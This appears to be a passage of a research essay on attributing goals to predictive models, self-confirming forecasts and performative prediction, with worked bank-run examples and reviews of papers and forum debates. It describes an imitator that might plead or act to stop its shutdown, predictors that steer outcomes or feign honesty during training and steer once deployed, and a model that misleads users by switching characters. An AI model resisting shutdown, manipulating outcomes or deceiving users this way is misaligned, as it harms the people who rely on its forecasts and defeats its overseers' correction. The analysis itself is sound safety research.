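No one could build Block's table either. If the judge had only ten possible remarks at each of 100 turns, the table would have to cover 10^100 conversations, far more than the roughly 10^80 atoms in the observable universe. This gives some support to a point Dennett makes about his own view. A simple thermostat could control a water tank as easily as a boiler. If we add sight, some knowledge of geography and the ability to shop for cheap fuel, it needs far more internal structure, and fewer other systems could produce the same behavior. In practice, then, we can learn something about a system's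 internal structure from rich behavior. From an imitator's behavior, we can infer that the network must somehow keep track of what people want. An expert on salesmen also has to keep track of what they want, whether or not he wants to sell anything himself.

*Behaviorism and psychologism*, a reply to Block's paper, disputes that his machine shows internal processing to be relevant. It attributes the machine's lack of intelligence to its linguistic behavior instead of its processes. If that is right, a tester might still find the answer in outputs, but a match with Aunt Bertha's would not be enough.

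### A preference that nearly everyone shares

The distinction between conditional and unconditional preferences works well for rent, because landlords and tenants want opposite things, but it is less helpful if nearly everyone in the data wants the same thing. In a footnote, the *FAQ* considers a predictor trained on all humans that ends up with some values they all share. Porby grants that this predictor would not be strictly goal agnostic, but is content with that because its goals would be moderate ones that every human endorses.

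The footnote gives no example, but avoiding death is an obvious candidate. Dennett lists survival first among the basic desires that we should attribute to people by default. Suppose that characters in danger choose the safer of two options 98% of the time, while characters who didn't care whether they lived would choose it 50% of the time. An exact imitator also chooses it 98% of the time. Its log-odds of choosing the safer option are 3.9 nats above indifference, but the same as those of the characters in the data.

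As in the three-action example, the test misses the preference because the baseline already contains it. But compared with people indifferent to death, the imitator favors survival in nearly every context where someone is in danger, which is about as consistent a direction as the criterion could require.

*Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally* defends attributing a goal to an animal that seeks food in many different ways, in response to different signals, if no single chemical explanation covers just those behaviors. This is a further reason to take such a pattern seriously in an imitator, whose characters run from fires, book medical scans and bargain with kidnappers. A wish to stay alive covers all of these behaviors, while no stock phrase or simple habit does.

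Porby's argument from breadth seems weaker here than it first looks. Adding computer programs and laboratory records to the data doesn't conflict with a preference for survival, because nobody's survival is at stake in most of those contexts. A person who wants to live doesn't show it while adding up figures either. Only contexts where people act against the preference can force a predictor to make it conditional.

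People choose death in some contexts, including martyrs' speeches, suicide notes and stories of soldiers who throw themselves on grenades. An exact imitator has to reproduce these choices, so its preference for survival can't be wholly unconditional. But people's preference for survival has exceptions too, and we still say that a man wants to live even if he would die for his children. Rare exceptions also have little effect on a model's training. Suppose that in one context in a million, 90% of people choose death, and a model predicts 50%. The error adds about 0.37 nats to the model's expected loss in that context, which is comparable to the penalty in the antichess example, but less than 0.0000004 nats when averaged over all contexts.

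A better defense of porby's view is that the characters don't all want the same outcome. Two soldiers on opposite sides both want to survive, and each may have to kill the other to do so. A novelist writing about them can want one of them dead for the sake of the plot. Both soldiers wish for "my" survival, but "my" refers to a different person in each text. A predictor that writes the whole battle accurately therefore has no consistent preference about who lives, although every soldier in it has one.

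That defense fails if the word "I" refers to the predictor itself. Suppose an operator uses an imitator's outputs as actions and tells it that he is about to switch it off. If the imitator responds as a person would to a threat of death, it will plead, bargain or try to stop him. Even if every human endorses their own wish to live, not every human would necessarily endorse a machine that acts on the same wish. So this shared preference may not be one of the harmless ones porby had in mind. It would also produce no departure from the training data for the test to detect, provided that the people in the data would respond that way in the same context.

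### Models as casts of characters

In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), researchers at the AI company Anthropic, use the idea that goals belong to characters to explain the company's Claude models. They propose that prediction training teaches a model to simulate many characters, or personas, and that later training selects and refines one of them, called the Assistant. They consider it risky to attribute goals to the model but sensible to attribute them to its characters. In a story partly written by one of their base models, Linda asks a former colleague, David, to recommend her for a job that he secretly wants, and he gives her a lukewarm reference. Writing this story requires keeping track of both characters' wishes, and no single preference about who gets the job would explain it.

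Marks and colleagues leave open whether the model also has goals of its own. On what they call the operating system view, it has none and runs the characters much as the laws of physics run the world. On the opposite view, the model is an alien creature that plays the Assistant for its own purposes and could stop. They also consider an actor that has its own goals but sets them aside while in character. As long as it did so, its behavior would show no departure, and its goals would count as idle under the criterion.

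The router view falls between the extremes. It holds that a simple mechanism selects which character the model simulates, and that this selection can serve a goal no character has. Suppose a developer trains a model to deny knowing what happened at the 2024 Olympics. The model can simulate Alice, whose knowledge runs to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge stops in 2020. It could simulate Alice most of the time and switch to Bob whenever the Olympics come up. The answers would mislead users, but neither Alice nor Bob would be lying.

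In a base model, a preference among characters would usually show up as a departure. If w(c|x) is the probability that the model gives to character c in context x, its output probabilities are

q(y|x) = Σ w(c|x) · p(y|x, c)

with the sum taken over the characters. Suppose that an opening comes from a cheerful author 60% of the time and from a gloomy one 40% of the time, and that they write happy endings 80% and 10% of the time respectively. Happy endings then follow in 52% of cases. A model that picked the cheerful author 90% of the time would write them in 73% of cases. Each ending would be perfectly in character, but the total would be too high. An exact match therefore leaves no room for this sort of favoritism unless the characters behave alike in the contexts where the model favors one of them.

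A test by Marks and colleagues shows how a preference can spread beyond the character that has it. They had Claude Sonnet 4.5 continue a user's unfinished message instead of answering as the Assistant. In the message, the user was about to flip a coin, and would ask for an easy dice calculation if it came up heads or a program to poison a city's water supply if it came up tails. The model continued with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1%. Across 50 versions with different tasks, some with heads and tails swapped, it consistently favored the outcome that led to the task the Assistant preferred. The base model usually gave each outcome about a 50% probability.

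This fits a possibility the *FAQ* raised in 2023, that fine-tuning a model to be a helpful assistant might build in values that no longer depend on the context. But the effect has limits. When Marks and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4.6 for a poem about cats without the usual chat formatting, it continued the request as if it were part of a computer file, much as a base model might, instead of writing a poem.

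Marks and colleagues see several possible explanations for the coin result. The model itself may have acquired the Assistant's preferences, or it may have learned to predict that events generally turn out as the Assistant would prefer. The Assistant's traits may also have spread to the other characters, including the user. All three would shift the coin result in the same direction, so the size of the shift can't show whose preference it reflects.

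## What happens when a prediction helps cause the data it is checked against?

An imitator's data exist before it produces anything, so a tester has a fixed distribution to compare it with. A published forecast may have no such distribution. If a newspaper reports that a bank will probably suffer a run, depositors may withdraw their money because of the report, so the frequency of bank runs depends partly on the forecasts.

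Researchers call a prediction performative when it changes the probability of what it predicts. In *Performative Prediction*, Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2021) give the example of a lender who estimates that an applicant is likely to default and so charges a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. A prediction can also make the predicted outcome less likely. For example, a forecast of light traffic on a road may attract enough drivers to jam it.

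### Three accurate forecasts of a bank run

Suppose that a newspaper publishes a model's forecast q, the probability of a run on a particular bank, and let f(q) be the chance of a run once depositors have read it. Forecasts up to 0.3 reassure them, and f(q) is 0.1. Forecasts of 0.7 or more cause a panic, and f(q) is 0.9. Between these values the chance rises steadily:

f(q) = 0.1 + 2(q − 0.3)

A forecast is self-confirming if q = f(q), which makes it a fixed point of f. On the sloping part, q = 0.1 + 2(q − 0.3) gives q = 0.5. The flat parts add 0.1 and 0.9, so this bank has three self-confirming forecasts:

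| Forecast | Chance of a run after publication | Departure in log-odds | Average log loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.325 |
| 0.4 | 0.3 | +0.44 | 0.632 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.693 |
| 0.6 | 0.7 | −0.44 | 0.632 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.325 |

The forecasts 0.1 and 0.9 are equally accurate by any standard that compares a forecast with what follows. Both match the data and have the same log loss. But among 100 such banks, a forecast of 0.1 leads to about 10 runs and a forecast of 0.9 leads to about 90. A forecaster who had bet against the banks' shares could publish 0.9 every time and have as good a record as one who wanted the banks to survive.

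The departure criterion would detect no preference in either of them, because it compares q with the frequency of runs, and that frequency has already shifted to match the forecast.

Self-confirming forecasts also occur outside this example. *Performative Prediction: Past and Future* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) traces the subject to Oskar Morgenstern, who argued in 1928 that a published economic forecast would invalidate itself by changing what people did. In 1954, Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, answered that an accurate public forecast exists whenever the outcome responds continuously to the forecast. For a single probability, this is true because the curve f(q) starts at or above 0 when q is 0 and ends at or below 1 when q is 1, so if the curve is continuous, f(q) must equal q at some point.

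If the chance of an event does not vary continuously with the forecast, there may be no accurate forecast. Suppose drivers avoid a road when the forecast chance of a jam is above 0.5, which lowers the actual chance to 0.1. Otherwise they crowd onto it, which raises the actual chance to 0.9. Every possible forecast is then wrong by at least 0.4, so the forecaster will depart from the data whether or not he cares about the traffic.

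### How retraining settles on one forecast

Developers usually respond to changing data by retraining. They fit the model to recent outcomes, publish its new forecasts, collect the new outcomes and repeat. Perdomo and colleagues call the idealized version repeated risk minimization. With log loss, the best fit to a set of outcomes is their frequency, so each forecast equals the chance of a run that the previous one produced:

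q(next) = f(q)

If the model's first forecast is 0.45, depositors run on the bank 40% of the time, so the next forecast is 0.4. That forecast lowers the rate to 30%, and the next one, 0.3, lowers it to 10%. The forecast then stays at 0.1. If the first forecast is 0.55, the later ones are 0.6, 0.7 and finally 0.9. The distance from 0.5 doubles each round until the forecast reaches a flat part of the curve, so a difference of 0.1 between the two first forecasts grows to 0.8.

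Chance alone could produce the initial difference. If developers estimate a true rate of 50% from 100 banks, the standard error is 5 percentage points, the distance from 0.5 to 0.45 or 0.55. Ordinary sampling error could therefore determine whether the model ends up forecasting calm or panic. Someone who preferred one result could also shift the first forecast by the same amount.

The final data show no sign of either cause. A tester who had kept the earlier rounds would find some mismatches between forecasts and outcomes, but they would be misleading. As the forecasts fall from 0.45 to 0.1, each one is higher than the rate of runs that follows, so the model seems to favor runs even though its forecasts are helping to prevent them.

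The starting forecast matters so much here because f is steep near 0.5, where changing the forecast by one percentage point changes the chance of a run by two points. Suppose instead that f(q) = 0.35 + 0.5q, for which the only self-confirming forecast is 0.7. Each round of retraining now halves the distance to 0.7. A start at 0.1 leads to 0.4, 0.55 and 0.625, and a start at 0.9 leads to 0.8, 0.75 and 0.725, so both models approach the same forecast. Perdomo and colleagues prove more generally that retraining converges to a single stable model from any start if the loss is sufficiently well behaved and the model's influence on the data is weak enough. They also show that retraining can fail to converge if any of their assumptions fails. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) notes that when the influence is strong, a single stable model may not exist, or finding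 one may be computationally intractable.

Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, argues that the start often matters less than this suggests. He divides the outcome into a part that does not depend on the model, such as the quality of a video, and a part that follows the model's prediction, such as the extra viewing a video gets because a website displays it prominently. In the simplest version, the average outcome for an item x is

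αs(x) + βh(x)

where s is the stable signal, h is the current prediction, and α and β are their strengths. Under retraining, any initial error shrinks by a factor of β each round. If β is 0.9 and α is 0.1, about a tenth of the error remains after 22 rounds, and the predictions settle on the stable signal even though the model's own influence is nine times as strong.

If β is above 1, as in the steep part of the bank's curve, errors grow instead. Hardt shows that a penalty on large predictions can still make retraining reach the same result wherever it starts. With a penalty of strength δ, errors shrink whenever the absolute value of β is less than 1 + δ. But the penalty also divides every prediction by 1 + δ. With β = 2 and δ = 4, the model ends up predicting a fifth of the average outcome for every item. Hardt emphasizes that the model still ranks the items correctly. However, a tester who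 compared its predictions with the data would find them all far off in the same direction, because of the penalty and not a preference.

The false negative therefore depends on how people respond to the forecasts. If the forecasts influence people so weakly that only one is self-confirming, an exactly accurate forecaster has to give that one. With several self-confirming forecasts, it could give any of them and still be accurate, and an accident of the first batch can determine which one it gives as easily as a purpose can.

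### Stability and optimality

Perdomo and colleagues distinguish two senses in which a model can be good when it affects its own data. Let L(r, c) be the average loss of a forecast r when the chance of a run is c. A forecast q is performatively stable if no other forecast would do better on the data that q produces:

L(q, f(q)) ≤ L(r, f(q)) for every forecast r

It is performatively optimal if no other forecast would do better on the data that the other forecast would itself produce:

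L(q, f(q)) ≤ L(r, f(r)) for every forecast r

The chance of a run stays fixed as the forecast varies in the first comparison, but changes with the forecast in the second. With log loss, a forecast is stable exactly when it is self-confirming, so 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9 are all stable in the original bank example. Only 0.1 and 0.9 are also optimal, because their loss of 0.325 is the lowest of any forecast.

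A stable forecast can have a higher loss than another forecast would have once people reacted to it. When the forecast is 0.5, half of the banks suffer runs, and no other forecast does better on those data. But switching to 0.1 or 0.9 would cut the loss by more than half once depositors had reacted. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable models to echo chambers because the data these models produce never contradict them.

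They check for stability by collecting data under current conditions, finding the model that fits those data best, and seeing whether it beats the one in use. For a forecaster scored by log loss, this is essentially the departure test. Finding no departure therefore establishes stability, which is a property of one forecast and the data that followed it.

Certifying that a model is optimal requires much more. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) points out that the model must be compared with every alternative, each judged on the data it would have produced. Similarly, a tester who wants to know whether a forecaster favored runs has to know whether a forecast of 0.1 would also have come true, and he can't learn that from a record that contains only forecasts of 0.9.

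### Learning and steering

Hardt and Mendler-Dünner divide a new forecast's loss into two parts. If the current forecast is q and the new one is r, then

L(r, f(r)) = L(r, f(q)) + [L(r, f(r)) − L(r, f(q))]

The first term is the new forecast's loss on current data, and reducing it is learning in the ordinary sense. The bracketed term is the change in loss caused by the new forecast's effect on the data. Reducing this term is called steering.

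Suppose that the newspaper has been publishing 0.1 and 10% of banks have suffered runs. A forecast of 0.9 has a loss of 2.083 on those data. Once the forecast has caused a panic, its loss is 0.325, so the steering term is −1.758. Anyone who judged the forecast only on past data would reject it as badly miscalibrated, although it would become perfectly calibrated soon after publication.

A forecaster who cares only about his score, and has no wish for a bank run, can still have a reason to steer, because some outcomes are easier to predict than others. If a panic were slightly more reliable, so that f leveled off at 0.95 instead of 0.9, the highest self-confirming forecast would be 0.95, with a loss of 0.199, while the loss for the forecast of 0.1 would still be 0.325. A forecaster who took his own influence into account would choose to forecast 0.95, making a run likely, and his forecasts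 would still match the frequency of runs exactly.

Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023) study this incentive for a class of scores in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*. A scoring rule is proper if a forecaster who can't influence the outcome gets the best expected score by reporting the probability he believes. It is strictly proper if no other report does as well. Log loss with the sign reversed is one such rule. They prove in an appendix that, under any strictly proper rule, the best-scoring self-confirming forecast never lies between other self-confirming forecasts. With two outcomes, it is always the highest or the lowest. Such a rule rewards honest reporting, but it also scores some honest reports higher than others, depending on the outcomes they help cause.

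Training may not produce a predictor that acts on this incentive. Oesterheld and colleagues observe that a forecaster could instead hold its estimate of the outcome fixed while it adjusts its forecast, then update the estimate and repeat. Under suitable conditions, this process leads to a self-confirming forecast, but the starting point determines which one, as it does in retraining.

### When the best-scoring forecast is inaccurate

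So far the forecasters have matched their data, but a forecaster who tries to get the best possible score may not. Perdomo and colleagues show this with a biased coin. In one version of their example, the coin lands heads with probability 0.7 plus a fifth of the amount by which the published forecast exceeds 0.5. The only stable forecast is 0.75. But the forecast with the lowest squared loss (the average squared difference between forecast and outcome) is about 0.83, although the coin then lands heads only about 77% of the time.

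Oesterheld and colleagues prove that for every strictly proper scoring rule and every forecast strictly between 0 and 1, there is a response function f for which that forecast is the only self-confirming one but another forecast has a better expected score. They also prove that if f is drawn at random from a broad class of smooth functions, the best-scoring forecast is almost never self-confirming, leaving aside forecasts of exactly 0 or 1.

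For two outcomes and log loss, their condition for a best-scoring forecast reduces to

q − f(q) = f′(q) · q(1 − q) · log[q/(1 − q)]

where f′(q) is the slope of f, or how strongly a small change in the forecast affects the chance of a run. Without influence the slope is zero, so the right side is zero and the forecast is accurate. If a higher forecast makes the event more likely, the best-scoring forecast exaggerates. It lies above the true chance when it is over 0.5 and below it when it is under 0.5.

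The original bank example escapes this result because its curve is flat around 0.1 and 0.9. Near those forecasts, a small exaggeration makes the forecast less accurate without making the outcome any more predictable. Oesterheld and colleagues have a bank-run example of their own with no flat parts:

f(q) = q − 1.5(q − 0.1)(q − 0.6)(q − 0.9)

The self-confirming forecasts are 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9. Under log loss, however, the best-scoring forecast is about 0.973, even though it produces a run only about 93.7% of the time. Raising the forecast from 0.9 to 0.973 would increase the loss by 0.061 if runs still happened 90% of the time. But the higher forecast also makes runs more frequent, and therefore more predictable, which lowers the loss by 0.134.

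Here the forecast does depart from the actual frequency. Its log-odds are higher by about 0.88 nats, which is more than the excess of sea stories in the first section. But a tester who required departures to go in a consistent direction could still miss the pattern. At a mirror-image bank, where the self-confirming forecasts are 0.1, 0.4 and 0.9, the same forecaster would report a 0.027 chance of a run when the resulting chance was about 0.063. He exaggerates danger at one bank and safety at the other, so no single preference for or against runs fits both.

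The tester could count a departure toward certainty as a separate direction, which would catch this forecaster. But that would also catch any model run at a low temperature, which exaggerates probabilities in the same way. To tell the two apart, the tester would have to check whether the exaggeration disappears when the forecast can't influence anything.

Oesterheld and colleagues also bound the size of such errors. For two outcomes under log loss, the bound is about 0.22 times the steepest slope of f. If a one-point change in the forecast never changes the chance of the event by more than half a point, the best-scoring forecast is off by at most about 11 percentage points. Under the quadratic score, which is equivalent to squared loss, the limit is 25 points. In their numerical tests, both bounds were tight for straight-line responses with slopes up to 0.5. For steeper slopes, the largest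 errors were smaller, because the chance of the event follows the forecast so closely that even an exaggerated forecast is nearly accurate.

Another simulation used forecasts over five outcomes, the quadratic score and 1,000 random response functions, 948 of which gave results in time. The distance between the best-scoring forecast and the resulting probabilities averaged 0.100. Distance here is the square root of the summed squared errors, so 0.100 could mean that one outcome is about 7 percentage points too high and another 7 too low. The best-scoring forecast was farther from the self-confirming forecast, at 0.152 on average. These are toy models, and nobody knows how closely real audiences resemble a random response function, but the results suggest that the errors need not be negligible.

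A different scoring rule can only partly help. Oesterheld and colleagues show that, with two outcomes, a suitable rule can make the error as small as desired if the forecaster's influence has a known limit. But any such rule must make accuracy exponentially more important at some probabilities than at others, so an AI model trained on it might predict well near 2/3 and badly near 1/2. With three or more outcomes, no proper rule can make the error arbitrarily small for every response function within a given limit. A language model chooses among many thousands of possible next pieces of text, so this limitation applies whenever its predictions influence what comes next.

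The usual guarantee of honesty fails here because it was not designed for forecasts that affect the outcome. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) notes that most work on scoring rules assumes there is no such effect, and that McCarthy stated this assumption explicitly in a 1956 article. *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (Chan, 2022) finds that proper rules can reward experts for manipulating the world, and constructs a class of rules that removes this incentive in a model that includes audits.

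These results imply that a forecaster who steers only to improve his score will usually depart from the data, so the departure criterion has some chance of detecting him. But if a forecaster wants bank runs and will accept a slightly worse score, he can publish the self-confirming forecast of 0.9, and the criterion won't detect him.

### How a true prediction can be at fault

Accuracy is usually a merit because it shows that the forecaster knew something about the world. A self-confirming forecast can be accurate without any such knowledge, so it may be fair to blame a forecaster whose forecasts come true, even though that seems strange.

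Suppose that a software fault makes the bank model assign forecasts of 0.1 and 0.9 to 200 banks at random, and the newspaper publishes them. Of the 100 banks with a forecast of 0.1, about 10 suffer runs, and of the 100 with a forecast of 0.9, about 90 do. The model is perfectly calibrated, and it even seems to distinguish safe banks from dangerous ones. If the newspaper had not published the forecasts, and 10% of banks ordinarily suffered runs, only about 10 of the 100 banks with a forecast of 0.9 would have suffered one, and somebody would have looked for the fault.

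Publication therefore removes the error that would normally expose a bad forecast. A self-defeating forecast still produces a visible error, as when a road jams after a forecast of light traffic. But when the bank forecasts are compared with outcomes, which is the usual form of quality control, the faulty model appears accurate. The newspaper may then trust it more, and depositors may react more strongly to the next forecast. If developers retrain the model on the resulting runs, it will learn to classify the banks it picked at random as dangerous.

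A forecast of a bank run can change the chance of a run. If people overlook this, it is hard to hold anyone responsible. The developers can say they only made a prediction, and the depositors can say they only acted on it. Neither group intended to ruin a bank, and the forecast's accuracy gives nobody a reason to ask whether it helped cause the run.

A forecaster who understands how depositors will react can't cite accuracy as his reason for choosing 0.9 over 0.1 if he knows that both forecasts would come true. He needs some other reason, and comparing his forecasts with the outcomes won't reveal it.

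## Would training lead a predictor to choose among self-confirming predictions?

Since at least 2019, AI safety researchers have argued about whether ordinary training could lead a predictor to choose one self-confirming prediction over another.

### The case that a predictor would steer

Abram Demski's story *The Parable of Predict-O-Matic* (2019) is about an all-purpose prediction machine whose predictions may fulfill themselves. In a comment on *The Dualist Predict-O-Matic ($100 prize)*, John_Maxwell's 2019 reply to the story, Demski described one way this could happen. Suppose a man often asks the machine what he is going to do, and tends to do what it predicts. At first the machine predicts him as it would anyone else. Hearing the predictions makes him slightly more regular, the machine learns the new pattern, and he becomes more regular still. Demski argued that the machine and the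 man together are in effect optimizing for a self-confirming prediction, even though no part of the machine is searching for one. If the machine learned to anticipate this process, more of the optimization would happen inside it.

The forum post *Some reasons why a predictor wants to be a consequentialist* makes the stronger claim that there are reasons for a predictor to be a consequentialist. Here, a consequentialist is a system that pursues its objective as an expected utility maximizer would and considers every route to it, including manipulative outputs. For example, a model scored on how well it predicts a camera's images would do best by taking control of the camera and feeding it a blank picture forever.

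One answer is to train the model only on recorded data and never act on its outputs during training, so it never practices manipulation. The post's author doubts this is enough. A general predictor makes thousands of small decisions a second about which inputs to attend to and which calculations to run first, and training has tuned them all to improve accuracy. If the model later becomes able to affect what it predicts, it would naturally generalize by using that ability to improve accuracy too. The author calls this a default assumption and doesn't claim to be confident of it.

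### The gradient argument

A critic in the comments objected that people don't train predictors in a way that rewards this. Developers collect data from the world while the current model m is in use, then fit a new model μ to those data. The critic writes the quantity they reduce as L_m(μ), the new model's average loss on data that the old model helped produce. The worry about steering would apply if developers instead reduced L_μ(μ), each model's average loss on the data it would itself produce.

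For a single forecast q, where f(q) is the chance of the event once people have heard the forecast, the difference shows up in the derivative of the log loss:

d/dq L(q, f(q)) = (q − f(q)) / [q(1 − q)] + f′(q) · log[(1 − q)/q]

The first term reflects learning from the data as they stand, and the second reflects steering. Gradient descent, the standard training method, treats the recorded outcomes as fixed numbers (programmers call this a stop-gradient), so it computes only the first term. That term is zero only where q = f(q), so this training can settle only at a self-confirming forecast, as the title of Treutlein and Hudson's *Stop-gradients lead to fixed point predictions* indicates.

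The missing term can be large. In the bank example without flat parts, the best-scoring forecast is 0.973, where the first term is about +1.36 and the second is about −1.34. The two would cancel exactly if 0.973 were not rounded, so a learner that accounted for its own influence would stay at that forecast. Ordinary training would use only the first term and lower the forecast until it reached 0.9, where it is accurate.

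This supports the critic's conclusion. If part of a model makes a worse prediction now to make later ones easier, training penalizes that part for the error and gives it no offsetting reward. The post's author answered that an advanced model might predict honestly during training and start to steer only once deployed. The critic replied that a clumsier version would have to come first, and that gradient descent would weaken it because it would sometimes misjudge whether it was in training.

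That exchange is about steering that would never show up on the training data. The gradient argument seems right for steering that makes predictions less accurate on those data.

### When steering costs nothing

The argument holds only if steering increases the model's training loss. In the original bank example, the curve is flat around 0.1 and 0.9, so both terms of the derivative are zero at both forecasts. A model that forecast 0.9 because it favored bank runs would receive the same updates as one that forecast 0.9 because of an unlucky first batch of data, so training would neither reward nor remove the preference.

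Such a preference would still be hard to develop in a model that starts with a forecast of 0.1. Raising the forecast to 0.2 adds about 0.037 nats to the loss, because runs still happen 10% of the time, and raising it to 0.3 adds about 0.116. Training pushes any forecast between 0.1 and 0.5 back down toward 0.1. It would reinforce a preference for runs only if that preference moved the forecast past 0.5 in one step, and gradient descent usually takes small steps.

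Some situations have no such barrier. Suppose an app forecasts what share of a festival crowd will wear red, and the crowd matches whatever share it announces. Then f(q) = q, every forecast is self-confirming, and the first term of the derivative is zero everywhere. Ordinary training doesn't favor any forecast over another, so the choice could come from chance, a habit learned in other contexts, or a preference, and the gradient argument can't rule out the last. A learner that counts its influence would still behave differently, because it would push the forecast toward 0 or 1, where the crowd is easiest to predict.

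Real audiences are rarely so obliging, and a slight difference in reliability is enough to break the tie. Vanessa Kosoy, another commenter on John_Maxwell's post, gave a simple model of this. A predictor announces one of two outcomes, A or B. If it announces A, then A happens 99% of the time. If it announces B, then B always happens. The predictor assumes that its announcements have no effect and merely learns how often each outcome occurs. If it announces B with probability q, then B happens with probability

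q + 0.01(1 − q)

which is always more than q until q reaches 1. If developers retrained the predictor on the full results after each round, the share of A would shrink by 1% of its size every time. Starting from 50%, it would be about 18% after 100 rounds and below 1% after 400. No gradient passes through the world at any point, and each update only makes the predictor fit the existing data better. Yet it ends up making only the more reliable of the two prophecies.

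In a second remark, Kosoy suggested that some of the hypotheses in a Bayesian predictor might themselves be intelligent agents with goals. Such a predictor holds many hypotheses and, after each observation, multiplies the weight of each by the probability it gave to what happened. An agent could predict well to gain weight, then make a prediction designed to have irreversible effects in its favor. It would gain more weight if that prediction fulfilled itself and lose weight if the prediction proved false, though perhaps too late.

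In the bank example, suppose one hypothesis gives 0.1 and another 0.9. If the newspaper publishes 0.9, the log of the second hypothesis's weight relative to the first rises by an average of 1.76 nats per bank, equivalent to a factor of nearly six. If the newspaper publishes 0.1, the second hypothesis loses relative weight at the same rate. Learning therefore favors whichever hypothesis controls the published forecast, so an agent-like hypothesis that had gained enough weight elsewhere to control it could entrench itself here. Kosoy notes that realistic learning algorithms only approximate Bayesian inference, and it is unclear whether a trained network contains anything like separate hypotheses competing for weight.

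### What old data leave undecided

Most language models learn from text that people wrote before the model existed. A predictor that would allow for its own influence can therefore make the same predictions throughout training as one that would ignore it, so training on historical data favors neither. *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2024) lists four ways steering could arise without a gradient through the world. In one, the model learns only from historical data and then operates in a setting where it knows it can influence the outcome. Its behavior there depends on how it generalizes.

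John_Maxwell expected a predictor to ignore its own influence by default. He observed that today's learning algorithms treat data about themselves like any other data. A predictor could learn that a certain machine makes accurate forecasts without giving that machine any special role in its picture of the world. evhub replied that training favors simple models, and that a model that described itself would be simpler if it reused its prediction machinery to do so instead of storing the same information twice. John_Maxwell compared this to expecting a compression program to be unusually good at compressing its own source code. They did not reach agreement.

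*Conditioning Predictive Models* sets part of the problem aside by assuming that the predictor is myopic, meaning that it makes each output the best prediction possible and never chooses an early output to make later predictions easier. Whether training would produce such a model is a separate question. But even myopia doesn't determine whether the predictor outputs 0.1 or 0.9, because each is the best possible prediction once the newspaper has published it.

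The ideal predictor in porby's *One path to coherence* (2023) is supposed to have no preference among self-confirming predictions. In a footnote, porby describes its output as the distribution it would give if it didn't know the prediction was its own. It would have to consider all the predictors that might be making the forecast, so that no single predictor's quirks decided the result.

This kind of neutrality can conflict with accuracy. Suppose that 80% of the possible predictors would publish 0.1 and the rest would publish 0.9. A predictor that didn't know which of them it was would put the chance of a run at

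0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.26

But if the newspaper published that number, depositors would be reassured, and only 10% of banks would suffer runs. The neutral forecast would be too high by about 1.15 nats in log-odds at every bank of this kind. The departure criterion would therefore flag a predictor that favors neither outcome, but clear one that published 0.9 in order to cause runs. Retraining on the new outcomes would lower the neutral forecast to 0.1, so ordinary training would remove this neutrality.

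Porby suspects that training can get close to this ideal, but concedes in another footnote that the pull toward it seems weaker when a prediction affects its own outcome. A goal is less constrained there and has fewer opportunities to conflict with the model's other conditional preferences. *Implied “utilities” of simulators are broad, dense, and shallow* relies on the fact that training checks every output against a known answer, but a self-confirming prediction passes that check with any of several answers. Porby advises constraining such predictions explicitly in some other way.

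### Closing the loop

So far the model has learned from its own influence only when developers retrained it. Jan Kulveit, who leads a research group on systems of humans and AIs, expects this feedback to become faster. In *Why Simulator AIs want to be Active Inference AIs* (2023), he points out that a language model already acts on the world of text, because people post its answers, carry out its plans and pick up its way of explaining things. It lacks a quick way to register the effects, which continuous training on live data or access to the internet would provide.

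Kulveit draws on active inference, a theory from neuroscience on which a brain reduces its prediction errors by changing its beliefs to fit the world or by acting to make the world fit them. A man who expects to be holding a cup of tea can revise the expectation or reach for the cup. Kulveit argues that once a model's outputs influence its later training data, training could favor calculations that reduce loss through their effects on the world. For example, if a model finds a good way to explain a formula and people copy the explanation into papers and blogs, the next round of training will reinforce the calculation that produced it. He calls these expectations speculative and stresses that they don't require the model to be an agent or to want anything.

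In a 2024 interview with Daniel Filan, *Understanding Agency with Jan Kulveit*, Kulveit adds that an active inference system with no built-in preferences would by default try to make its environment more predictable. Animals avoid this because evolution gave them some fixed expectations, such as a normal body temperature, that experience can't revise.

The formula example is compatible with the gradient argument. The explanation is in the new data, so a model that reproduces it fits the data better. Retraining therefore favors outputs that spread, whether or not they make the world predictable. In Kosoy's example, the outputs that spread also make the world more predictable, since the more reliable prophecy gradually displaces the other. In the bank example, retraining doesn't favor the more predictable outcome. If the panic were more predictable, with f leveling off at 0.95, a model that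 started at 0.1 would still stay at 0.1 however often developers retrained it. A closed loop lets a model's influence reach its training data, but a general pressure toward predictability also requires something that compares how well different forecasts would do after people had reacted to them.

### Experiments on hidden incentives

Some training methods make that comparison. In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) tested whether these methods lead to steering. Auto-induced distributional shift occurs when a learner's behavior changes its own data. They call an incentive to cause such a shift hidden if the learner wouldn't learn to pursue it more often than chance, even with unlimited capacity and training.

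In their first test, a model predicted two random numbers at each step, both with an average of 0. The score was squared error, so the best immediate prediction for each was 0. But if the model predicted more than 0.5 for the second number, the first number would be exactly 0 on the next step. Predicting just over 0.5 adds about 0.25 to the present error. If the first number normally has a variance of 1, this removes an average error of 1 from the next step, so a model that took future error into account would predict just over 0.5.

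The second test was a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which an agent plays against its own previous move. Cooperating on the previous move raises the current reward by 1, while cooperating now lowers it by 0.5. Always cooperating gives an average reward of 0, compared with −0.5 for always defecting. The agent was meant to maximize only its immediate reward, so the intended behavior was to defect.

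Krueger and colleagues first trained learners on the immediate loss or reward alone. They then added an outer loop called population-based training, which runs many learners in parallel. At regular intervals, it replaces the worst-performing 20% with copies of the best 20%, then randomly adjusts settings such as the learning rate. The outer loop used the same measure of performance as before but selected among learners whose past behavior had affected their results.

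| Training setup | Did it produce steering? |
|---|---|
| Immediate loss or reward only | Almost never |
| With population-based training | Often, if the population was large; short intervals also increased it |
| With an outer loop that maximized summed reward (second test) | Only if it summed over more than one step |
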